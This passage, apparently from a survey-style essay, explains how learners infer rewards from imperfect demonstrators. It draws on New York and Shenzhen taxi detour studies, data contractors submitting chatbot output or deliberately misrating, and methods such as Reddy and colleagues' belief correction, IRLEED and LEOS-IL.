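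The flat fare removes the taxi driver's reason to detour, so the JFK figure should mostly reflect ability. JFK trips averaged nearly 19 miles, compared with 10 for the metered airport trips, and they cross the same river, so a driver who doesn't know the way has at least as many chances to make a mistake. Uber drivers usually followed satellite navigation and taxi drivers usually didn't, but this seems to have made less than 1% difference.

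Ability could matter more than this if Uber drivers, whose JFK trips were metered, padded their own routes by just enough to hide the taxi drivers' mistakes. But they should then have padded more when Uber raised its fares at busy times (by 54% on average in these data), and their JFK routes hardly changed. On metered airport trips they did drive a little over 1% farther when fares were high, so Uber drivers are not a perfectly honest standard of comparison. Uber also supplied its own data and employed one of the researchers.

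In an older sample, from 2013, the excess was 12.4% on metered airport trips and 7.7% on flat-fare ones. Liu and colleagues had to match trips more loosely that year, which lowered the Manhattan benchmark by about 5 percentage points and inflated both figures. Correcting for this leaves roughly 7% and 3%, so poor navigation may have mattered more in 2013, though still less than the incentive created by the meter.

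For trips between Midtown and LaGuardia, tolls and distances show which of three common routes a driver took. Taxis on the longest route, by the FDR Drive, needed 5% more time than taxis going through the Midtown Tunnel at about the same time. The FDR Drive taxis were 6% quicker than those on the Queensboro Bridge, so the long route was sometimes a sensible way to avoid a crowded bridge. But the drivers who had made this trip most often were the most likely to take a longer and slower road than a matched driver. If ignorance were the main cause of these detours, they would have been the least likely to do so. Perhaps experience teaches drivers which detours pay, or perhaps drivers who like detours look for passengers on this route.

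Uber drivers also learned to choose slightly shorter routes with experience. When a driver's total number of trips grew tenfold, their routes became about 0.9% shorter relative to those of the matched taxis. Novices without satellite navigation would probably improve more, because drivers who follow it have little left to learn about routes.

Liu and colleagues traced 1,999 people who drove taxis in 2013 and worked for Uber by 2016. As taxi drivers, they took longer routes on metered airport trips than Uber drivers did. Once they were at Uber, the remaining taxi drivers drove 5.4% farther than they did. The change suggests that a driver's reliability depends on the job as well as the person. It doesn't prove on its own that these drivers had been cheating, because they also had three more years of driving experience and a navigation app.

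*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) finds more stable differences between taxi drivers. It reports that some drivers almost never detour, and that those who take longer detours also take them more often. Both findings can hold if only some drivers respond to the temptation. Drivers who regularly detour aren't necessarily committing fraud, though, since a wrong map can also cause repeated detours.

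The location of the New York detours is worrying for IRL because they were concentrated around an airport, much like the misleading trips in the earlier invented case. Taxi data from Manhattan would contain few misleading trips, but at LaGuardia the ratio of taxi to Uber distance had a second peak at around 1.15, so longer routes were too common there to stand out as anomalies.

### Drivers who are still learning

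The most detailed field evidence on inexperience comes from *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2019), which applied IRL to the movements of Shenzhen taxi drivers as they looked for passengers. Drivers who started in July 2016 raised their average hourly earnings by up to 25% within six months, while the earnings of experienced drivers barely changed.

To find out what drivers learn, Pan and colleagues divided the city into 1,158 cells and the day into five-minute slots, then estimated how much weight each driver gave to ten features of a place and time. Four features were personal, such as the distance from the driver's home, and the other six were the same for everyone, such as the usual number of pickups, the length of trips starting there, and the traffic. The team estimated the weights separately for each month and compared July 2016 with each of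 the next five months.

They did this for 200 drivers whose hourly earnings had risen most and for 200 whose earnings had stayed level. The weights did not change significantly for the drivers with level earnings. For the drivers whose earnings had risen, the weights on pickups, trip time and traffic had changed by December, while the weights on the personal features had not. One driver, whom the paper calls John, went from earning 42 yuan an hour to earning 52. He had begun to spend the morning rush hour in the busiest areas, which had been just as busy in July.

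Pan and colleagues call these weights preferences and conclude that drivers adjust them as they improve. It seems more likely that John wanted money just as much in July but didn't yet know where the passengers were. His believed reward moved closer to the true one, and this showed up as a change in preferences because the IRL method assumed he already knew the city.

The study by Pan and colleagues provides less evidence about true beginners than its title suggests. The method needs drivers whose behaviour has settled, so the researchers chose both groups from the 3,000 highest earners each month. The study also doesn't separate skill from dishonesty, because hourly income also rises when a driver learns to overcharge. The weights describe only where drivers look for passengers, not how often a novice takes a passenger the wrong way.

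Systems that flag suspicious taxi trips don't show whether the driver was dishonest or inexperienced. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A taxi detour trajectory detection model based on iBAT and DTW algorithm*, set out to identify detour fraud among nearly 20,000 taxis in Nanjing. They accept that some unusual routes are well meant, such as a shortcut or a way round congestion, so they flag a trip only if it is rare, has an unusual shape, takes too long and covers too much distance. This rules out clever shortcuts, but an honest novice's trip meets all four conditions if the driver gets lost. The reported false positive rate of 1.64% is for detecting detours, and the trajectory data don't include drivers' reasons for making them.

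### Passing off a chatbot's work

Like taxi passengers in a strange city, buyers of AI training data often cannot tell how good the work is. The best-documented form of dishonesty among data workers is submitting a chatbot's answers as their own. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can include more than ten thousand people. Contractors are not allowed to use AI for the work. Two of the three said that people had been fired for using it, and one admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter.

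Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. Contractors who break such a rule and hide it are being dishonest about who did the work, whether or not they could have done it themselves. The one who admitted using AI spoke of needing "a little boost" and of finding no joy in the job, which could equally describe a bored expert or a struggling one.

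None of this gives a rate, but a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, comes closer. It ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers to write text, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The share of workers who submit such answers could be much lower or higher, because the survey counted researchers who had noticed them at least once. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that less experienced researchers miss cases, but people who have run more studies have also had more chances to notice one.

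Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

Not all of this is fraud. Only about 21 of the 44 researchers (calculated from the survey's percentages) had warned workers against using language models, so many of the workers may not have known that anyone objected. Nine of the 44 said workers had openly told them about it. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed themselves used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had no rule against it.

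The signs that researchers rely on are also ambiguous. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, but fluent writers can have such a style and careless ones can work fast without using a chatbot. Still, 17 of the 44 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. When the job is to pick the better of two answers, these signs mostly disappear because there is no writing to examine. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that existing detection methods mainly look for differences in writing style.

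Where the answers come from matters for a learner, even when the answers are good. Fourteen of the 44 researchers had noticed that different workers gave very similar answers. Workers who consult the same model will share its errors, even if they have no belief or motive in common.

### Choosing the worst answer

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor chose at random without paying attention. The confession is direct evidence of intent, which ratings alone could not provide, but it comes from one anonymous person and doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

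Sabotage does more harm than choosing at random, but it requires knowing which answer is worst. In the earlier example, the rewards of two answers differ by 4. If a tenth of raters choose at random, a reward model trained as if every rater were honest will estimate the difference at about 2.6. If that tenth instead try to pick the worse answer, and are as good at finding it as honest raters are at finding the better one, the estimate falls to about 2.0.

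The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. That is probably right if only one person does it, since a single saboteur among 200 raters would lower the estimate only from 4 to about 3.8.

### Careless work and work beyond a rater's skill

Reports about other data workers often don't separate inexperience from fraud. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a programme in which the data company Scale AI recruited supposed experts to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call "spam", which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by GPT. Gibberish suggests that someone wanted to be paid without working, but incorrect information could be an honest mistake, especially if, as a former contributor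 alleged, the programme began with no authentication. A count of spam therefore measures bad work rather than dishonesty. Scale AI disputed the story, and ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes the company's reply that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

There is less evidence of honest error, although the conditions for it are easy to find. In an early case, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes training documents that asked contractors to judge advice from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on doses of a blood pressure drug. It also describes instructions that they did not need to check facts rigorously. A rater with no medical training could follow those instructions in good faith and still approve a wrong dose. Finding out how often this happened would require a pharmacist to rate the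 same answers.

Pressure can make skilled and honest people careless too. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert recalls that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues lost their pay for any task that ran over. The account contains no measure of the quality of the work. If the quality did suffer, a search for fraud would not have helped, and neither would training, since the workers already knew how to do the tasks.

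An Athens-style experiment could separate these causes. An employer could give the same tasks to two random groups of workers and tell one group that an expert will check every answer. Lack of skill would affect both groups equally, so any difference between them would come from dishonesty or lack of effort. None of these reports describes such a test. They also cover only written answers and ratings, not recordings people make of themselves using a computer or steering a robot.

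Even a worker's track record can mislead, because accounts change hands. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters let a dealer begin to open an account on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, using a Spanish phone number and a connection that made the dealer appear to be in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. The buyer of such an account deceives the platform about their identity and location, but may still do the work honestly and well. If they don't, a learner that relies on the account's track record would have no warning that somebody else was now using it.

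## How can a learner correct for mistaken beliefs?

An honest driver with a bad map still wants a quick trip, so a learner that discards the driver's trips loses evidence about the goal. The learner can instead keep every trip, but it must find out what the driver believed and then infer which goal would explain the trips if those beliefs were true.

### Learning what people think their actions do

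In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) showed how to correct for mistaken beliefs about dynamics, the rules that determine what each action leads to. A driver who skids on an icy road may have steered well for the road they thought they were on. Their actions are poor in the real world but close to the best under their internal model, the rules they imagine.

Ordinary IRL takes the dynamics as known and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues begin the other way round, with tasks whose rewards they already know:

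1. Record a person's actions on several of these tasks, such as steering to a marked spot.
2. Propose an internal model. Together with a task's known reward, it determines how valuable each action would seem to someone who believed it. The calculation is the usual one for Q, but takes its expectation over what the person thinks will happen next.
3. Turn those values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, and adjust the internal model until the recorded actions are as likely as possible.
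4. Keep that model fixed and run ordinary IRL on new tasks, where the reward is unknown.

Shah and colleagues also learned about the person from tasks with known rewards, but they had to learn the person's whole way of planning. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the person plans well and learned only the person's beliefs, which is a much smaller task.

In the taxi example, suppose that route B is cobbled and the learner is trying to infer how much passengers dislike cobbles. On the drive home, when the novice driver cares only about time, they take B on 73% of trips. With α = 1, this implies they think B is a minute quicker. With passengers on board, the same driver takes B on only 12% of trips, as if A were better by 2 minutes. Since the driver thinks B saves a minute, passengers must dislike the cobbles as much as 3 extra minutes of travel. A learner that assumed the driver knew the true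 times, with A 4 minutes quicker, would expect the driver to take B on even fewer trips. It would wrongly conclude that passengers like cobbles enough to accept a trip 2 minutes longer to ride on them.

One training task isn't enough to identify a person's mistaken beliefs. If the person has only ever steered towards one target, the learner can explain their actions by assuming they believe every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations on several tasks, so that one set of beliefs has to fit them all. They can also require that whatever the person expects to happen is something a real action could bring about. Under this rule, the learner can infer that someone confuses the left button with the down button, but not that they believe a button teleports them.

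### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

The first tests used simulated people on a 7-by-7 grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. These people had the controls mixed up, so pressing left might move them down. The method recovered the mix-up more accurately with more training tasks. It did worse when the mix-up differed from square to square, and the rule about real actions then helped only sometimes. In another test, the method correctly recovered a simulated person's belief that the keys set an object's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration.

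Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer rewards from people with scrambled controls. Standard IRL, which assumed that the people knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm recovered them accurately once it used the learned model of what people believed the buttons did. Learning the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

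In the human test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five recorded attempts at each of nine landing sites. The players tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity, and the internal model that best explained their play was a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues also found that the model from earlier players matched the one fitted to each new player's own attempts, so the players seem to have shared a misconception.

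The researchers then used the model to help the players. A program inferred from each key press where the player was trying to go, then took the action that would actually get there. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, players landed between the flags significantly more often and crashed less often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

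This is good evidence that the learned model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players held a false belief. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly also plays as if the game were slower. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would suit a slow player just as well. Reddy and colleagues also allow that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. They didn't try to infer the human players' rewards, so the evidence that the method improves IRL comes from simulations.

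### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Often there are no tasks with known rewards, so the learner has to infer both the beliefs and the goal from the same data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) presented an early method of this kind. It was designed to estimate the real dynamics from less data by using what an expert's actions reveal about them. According to Reddy and colleagues, the algorithm constrains the expert's beliefs to match reality, so it can't account for an expert who is mistaken.

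Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the two differ, but at a price. They look for the reward and the beliefs that maximise the average of

log P(action | reward, beliefs) + λ × log P(what happened next | beliefs)

The first term favours explanations that fit the person's choices. The second penalises beliefs that fit the facts badly. λ sets the strength of this penalty, so it reflects how well informed the learner assumes the person is.

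Wei and colleagues point out that without the second term, the learner can't distinguish a high reward from a falsely optimistic belief. The novice who takes B on 73% of trips acts as if B were a minute better. They may think B is a minute quicker and have no other reason to take it. They may know it is 4 minutes slower but like something about it that is worth 5 minutes to them. They could even think B is 10 minutes quicker but dislike it enough to offset 9 of those minutes. All three explanations fit when λ is near 0, but a very high λ forces the learner to conclude that the novice knows the travel times and likes B.

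Wei and colleagues tested three values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid, using 100 trips by a simulated expert heading for the top right corner, which held all of the true reward. The method assigned 21% of the reward to that corner with λ = 0.001, 43% with λ = 0.5 and 41% with λ = 10. At the lowest setting, it also inferred that the expert believed illegal diagonal moves were possible, most of them towards the goal. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, their two algorithms did better than earlier methods in six of nine settings.

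However, a fairly high λ suited these experts because they knew how their world worked, and it would be the wrong assumption for a novice. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, however poor. Nobody has to specify how people plan or what they believe, because the model learns the connection from examples. But the examples must come with known rewards, so the method again needs something like the drive home.

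### When the mistake is about the reward

Most of this work assumes that people know what they want but are wrong about what their actions do. Zheng and colleagues' new driver is wrong about the cost of each road, and those costs are the reward the learner is trying to recover. This mismatch is the main difficulty in applying the correction to novices.

A learner can partly correct for a mistaken belief by splitting the reward into parts. In the cobbles example, the learner treated travel time as a fact the driver could be wrong about and the dislike of cobbles as a preference the driver understood, so it could recover the preference despite the false belief. This keeps the error out of the rest of the reward, but the learner still needs another source for the facts the driver got wrong.

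A learner can easily correct for mistaken beliefs about travel times, since a GPS log shows how long each trip took. Mistaken beliefs about other costs are harder to correct for. Zheng and colleagues' road costs also depend on safety, and a novice who wrongly thinks a junction is safe may drive through it for months without leaving any sign of the mistake in the log.

The learner can also ask the demonstrator for more demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests new ones in which the person pays attention to features they neglected the first time. The method then gives each feature its own reliability in each batch, high if the person has just been told to attend to it and low otherwise, while the reward stays the same throughout. If a driver wasn't thinking about cobbles in the first batch, their driving therefore isn't treated as evidence that cobbles don't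 matter. This should work well for neglect, but probably not for false beliefs, because a driver who wrongly thinks A is slow will take B more often when asked to concentrate on time.

### Learning from demonstrators who improve

A novice's later behaviour can also reveal the missing facts, because drivers choose differently once they have experienced the true travel times. In the earlier example, one normal drive along A cut the novice's share of trips along B from 73% to 18%. An observer who sees that drop across a hundred such drivers, and knows that B takes 14 minutes, can infer that their estimate for A fell from 15 minutes to 12.5. If the drivers average their drives along A, and each had made only one before, the second must have taken 10 minutes, which is the true time. The observer needs to see the drivers' choices both before and after that drive, and to know the rule they use to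 update their estimates.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that the behaviour of someone who is still learning can reveal things that an expert's can't. In its simplest example, an observer wants to know which fruit a person prefers. The person can choose an action that usually produces an apple or one that usually produces a banana, but sometimes the results are switched.

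If the results are switched half the time, the choice makes no difference, and an expert who knows this always picks at random. A novice who doesn't know it tries one action, gets an apple, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if they like apples or to switch if they don't. Suppose a liked fruit is worth 1, a disliked one is worth −1, the untried action stays at 0, and α = 1. The novice then repeats the action with probability 0.73 if they like apples and 0.27 if they don't, so a single repetition raises the odds that they like apples by a factor of 2.7.

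The same thing can happen with the bridge in the first section, where expert drivers behaved identically under the true and altered road costs. Under the altered costs, a beginner who judges each turn by its immediate cost would be drawn to the bridge at first, then find that the saving disappears on the other side. Giles and Chan built a small problem of this kind with four possible reward functions. Observing an expert left all four equally likely, while observing a learner with α = 5 eventually made the observer certain of the right one.

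In a more ordinary grid with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than experts when both chose rather noisily (α = 2), but less informative when both chose precisely (α = 10). All the learners were simulated, and the observer knew their learning rule.

### Reading the direction of change

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from the direction in which a policy changes. They assume that the demonstrator makes small changes, each in the direction that increases total reward fastest:

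change in policy = η × (effect of the policy on each feature) × (weight of each feature)

Here η is the step size, and the features are things that might matter, such as minutes or cobbles. The observer estimates the policy in each period by copying the behaviour, calculates how a small change in that policy would affect each feature, and finds the weights that best explain the changes it saw.

The driver's policy at the junction can be written as a single number, the logarithm of the odds of taking B. For the novice, who takes B on 73% of trips, this number is 1. Raising it slightly lengthens the average trip at a rate of 4 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.79 minutes per unit. A driver who takes one step with η = 1 therefore lowers it from 1 to 0.21, which reduces the share of trips along B to 55%. An observer who sees the share fall from 73% to 55% can calculate the 0.79 drop and divide it by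 0.73 × 0.27 to recover the true gap of 4 minutes, even though the driver still takes the wrong road more often than not.

Ramponi and colleagues tested this on a grid with five kinds of area, each with its own weight. They could recover the weights from one step when they had enough trips to estimate the policy's effects accurately, but needed several steps when they had only five trips per step. The method also worked on three learners that didn't follow the assumed rule, including one that used Q-learning, a standard form of trial and error. It also inferred useful rewards for two simulated robots, using only the second half of the learning period because the first steps were too noisy.

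People don't announce changes in their policy, and a single trip provides little evidence about the current one. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, bundle consecutive trips and treat each bundle as if it came from a single policy. Larger bundles provide more data but mix older habits with newer ones. They used bundles of 15 trips on a 7-by-7 grid, and a program trained on the recovered reward scored about as well as one trained on the true reward (57.8 against 57.5). The first 750 of 5,000 trips were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. But the method assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's learning rule and step size, which are unknown for a demonstrator such as a taxi driver.

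Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn under a weaker assumption, namely that the demonstrator's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the best action by predicting that it is whatever the demonstrator did last, but it can't in general find out how much better that action is. For example, a driver who always takes route A is behaving perfectly whether A is 4 minutes quicker or the two routes are equal.

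The observer can learn more if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with estimates that approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then treat all the behaviour as an expert's, because the effect of the early mistakes fades as observations accumulate. If a novice takes B on 73% of the first ten trips and 1.8% of later trips, an observer who pools all the trips will estimate the gap at about 2.3 minutes after 100 trips and 3.7 after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who is so sure A is slow that they never try it, because their estimates don't approach the truth.

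### The cost of a wrong model of the person

Every correction in this section depends on a model of how the person thinks, and that model will never be exactly right. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward, but this does not establish how wrong the reward will be.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and then an optimistic one. They prove that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to an error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible, measured as a squared distance. For the proof, they imagine a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a distortion at precisely the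 actions in the data. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues' optimistic result adds the condition that, roughly, if raising some part of the reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. They measure this gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match.

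Small errors at the junction have small effects. If the learner is wrong by a minute about what the novice believes, its estimate of the novice's dislike of cobbles is also wrong by a minute.

Hong and colleagues also bound the gap in terms of how false the person's beliefs are, but this bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and beliefs that are off by 0.1, it allows a divergence of 40. Mistaking the novice at the junction for an expert produces a divergence of only about 2.4.

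The paper's experiments give more practical reassurance. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance, were short-sighted, or had not finished learning Lunar Lander. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the person. They also recorded ten real players, trained a program to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player towards this imitation. The inferred reward improved as the model did. The test treated the pooled imitation of all ten players as the "true" person, so the result is weaker evidence about any one of them.

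Giles and Chan found a much larger penalty. When an observer in their grid mistook a learner for an expert, the probability it gave to the true reward after 181 trips was barely above the 4% it started with. The two results are compatible, since a demonstrator who starts out knowing nothing is very far from an expert. The observer did best on the later trips, when the learner had begun to behave like an expert, and Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. The penalty was much smaller when the observer correctly treated the person as a learner but had the details wrong. For one type of learner, it still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the settings they tried.

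Chan and colleagues likewise found that using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. Correcting for inexperience is therefore probably worthwhile even with a rough model, if inexperience is the real problem.

### Mistaking a fraudster for a novice

Suppose the learner applies the correction to the fraudulent driver, who takes B on 88% of metered trips because the extra fare is worth 6 minutes of driving. The learner treats a quick ride as the known goal of metered trips and infers that the driver believes B is 2 minutes quicker. The driver has never believed this, but the inferred belief fits the metered trips perfectly and makes every detour look like an honest mistake.

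The belief that the learner wrongly attributed to the driver then distorts its other inferences. On fixed-fare trips the same driver takes B only 2% of the time, as if A were better by 4 minutes. A learner that still thinks the driver considers B 2 minutes quicker will conclude that fixed-fare passengers would accept up to 6 extra minutes to avoid B. No passenger has this preference, and the learner infers it only because it mistook the effect of the extra fare for a belief about speed. If roadworks later raise A to 18 minutes, B will be 4 minutes quicker, but the learner will keep sending these passengers along A.

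In Wei and colleagues' method, the value of λ determines which kind of driver the learner misjudges. If λ is low, the learner can wrongly attribute a fraudster's behavior to a false belief. A high λ prevents this error but also makes an honest novice appear to enjoy slow roads.

Methods that learn from improvement have a similar weakness, because a fraudster can improve at fraud. Suppose a driver starts by using both roads equally and gradually discovers that B pays better. After one learning step of the kind Ramponi and colleagues assume, with η = 1, the driver takes B on 62% of trips. An observer who thinks the driver is learning to save time will infer that B is 2 minutes quicker.

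The learner can avoid inventing beliefs for the driver if it infers the driver's beliefs from tasks where cheating brings no gain, such as the drive home, where the fraudster takes A. It then needs another explanation for the 88% figure for metered trips, and concludes that something about B must be worth 6 minutes to the driver. It can't tell from this whether the benefit goes to the passenger or the driver.

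## How can a learner use demonstrators of unequal skill?

A learner can estimate how often someone chooses badly even if it can't tell why. Several methods do this with only one extra piece of information, a label showing who gave each demonstration. They estimate each person's level of expertise and rely more on people with higher levels.

Estimating skill levels from behaviour avoids the need to grade people in advance, a step that can go wrong. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by how little of the day they spent without a passenger, then looked for a reward function that separated the ranks as much as possible. The ranking suits their aim of learning how good drivers find passengers, but as a grade for route choice it would favour drivers who cheat by taking longer routes. A driver who needs 10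 minutes to find each passenger has no passenger half the time if every trip takes 10 minutes, but only 42% of the time if a longer route makes every trip take 14 minutes. When Castro and colleagues also tried to learn navigation, they often found drivers in the wrong rank.

### From random mistakes to personal biases

The current methods descend from ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their motivating case is a program that learns chess from a large database of games. It doesn't know how strong the players are, but it knows who played which game. ILEED assumes that each person sometimes acts as the best policy would and otherwise picks at random. With expertise level ρ and n available actions,

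P(a|s) = ρ × (probability of a under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/n

The learner searches for the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recorded actions most likely. A person's expertise level can vary with the situation, so the learner can follow one person on washing dishes and another on vacuuming. In one simulation, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random on the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 out of 1 on average, and the policy learned from all three scored 0.70.

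ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of real chess players, which Beliaev and colleagues had divided by rating. Its estimated skill levels rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest. In another task, people steered a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. When trained only on demonstrations from the least skilled operators, ILEED succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 39% for a strong cloning method. When trained on everyone's demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

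Like RBIRL's reliabilities, the model of mistakes cannot describe someone who takes the worse road on most trips, whatever the value of ρ.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, closed it with IRLEED, which gives each demonstrator a precision, which works like the reliability α, and a personal bias, which the learner adds to the task reward before calculating Q. The paper describes this bias as an error in estimating the true reward, but the formula can equally represent a motive. At the junction, the novice who thinks A takes 15 minutes has a bias of 5 minutes towards B, and the fraudster who earns more on longer trips has a bias of 6 minutes.

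The learner then has to divide the explanation of each person's behaviour between the shared reward and that person's bias. It could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone by bias alone. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases. Suppose eight of ten drivers are honest experts, two are fraudsters, and all have long records and a precision of 1. Taken separately, the honest records imply that A is 4 minutes quicker than B, and the fraudulent ones that it is 2 minutes slower. A light penalty on squared biases puts the shared estimate at the average, 2.8 minutes. An ordinary fit to the pooled trips gives about 1.4, so IRLEED does better, but each fraudster still pulls its estimate towards B.

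In grid-world tests, IRLEED's policies did 30% better on average than those of ordinary IRL. But the simulated biases were random and averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out. Drivers who all profit from the same long roads would be biased in the same direction, and their biases would not cancel out. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward, or even a better estimate than ordinary IRL.

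### Guessing who made each choice

LEOS-IL, a method from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allows poor behaviour to have any pattern. It treats the data as coming from two pools, one of good behaviour and one of poor. Everyone draws on the same two pools, in different proportions. If w is a person's expertise level, then

that person's records = w × (good pool) + (1 − w) × (poor pool)

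where a record is one situation and the action that followed. Nobody has marked the records as good or poor, but each has a name on it. The learner therefore trains a classifier to guess the name from the situation and the action.

Suppose one driver has an expertise level of 0.9, another has 0.1, and both supply the same number of records. A good record then comes from the first driver with probability 0.9, and a poor one with probability 0.1. If a record has probability z of being good, an accurate classifier will name the first driver with probability

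0.1 + 0.8z

The learner can invert this calculation to infer a record's quality from the classifier's output. If the classifier gives the first driver a probability of 0.7, the record is good with probability 0.75. This only works if the drivers differ in expertise. Two drivers with the same expertise would draw on the pools in the same proportions, so their names would carry no information about quality.

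The learner doesn't know the expertise levels either, so it alternates between levels and scores:

1. Guess a level for each person at random, between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the classifier using those levels, and work out each record's probability of being good.
3. Set each person's level to the share of their records with a probability above 0.5.
4. Repeat. If everyone ends up with nearly the same level, start again from new guesses.

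In a second stage, a simulated agent practises the task and receives a higher reward for actions that the learner scores as likely to be good. The learner uses the agent's attempts as extra examples of poor behaviour, which improves the scoring while the agent still performs poorly. The learner also updates its list of the best demonstrations until the list stops changing.

Pan, Lu and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots that learn to walk, run or swim. Six demonstrators supplied 5,000 records each, mixed from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. Their expertise levels were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other, so 90% of the records in the second test were poor. The table gives average rewards. The last column is for GAIL, an established imitation method, when given only the good records.

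| Robot | Expertise levels | LEOS-IL | Best rival with the same data | GAIL, good records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 195 | 49 | 244 |
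| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

The estimates of expertise were off by less than 0.004 on average when the demonstrators' levels were widely spread, but were too high when the levels were close together. For the Ant robot, true levels of 0.05 to 0.15 were estimated as 0.15 to 0.25, though still in the right order. Nearly half the records that the first stage labelled good in that test were poor, and the second stage cut this to about 2%.

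These are impressive results for data that are nine-tenths poor, but the tests favoured the method. The data came from two pools, as LEOS-IL assumes. ILEED, one of the rivals, learns only from recorded data, without practice. LEOS-IL must also be given the share of records to trust in its second stage, and the researchers gave it the true share of good ones. When they trusted 20% of the Ant records in the harder test instead of the correct 10%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Trusting only 5% made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

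### Which pool is the good one?

LEOS-IL can sort the records into two groups, but it can't identify which group is good. Swapping the names of the pools and replacing every level w with 1 − w exchanges the two drivers' levels of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example, but leaves the predicted records unchanged. More data don't help, for the same reason that no amount of behaviour can distinguish a competent driver who wants short trips from one who wants long trips and always does the opposite.

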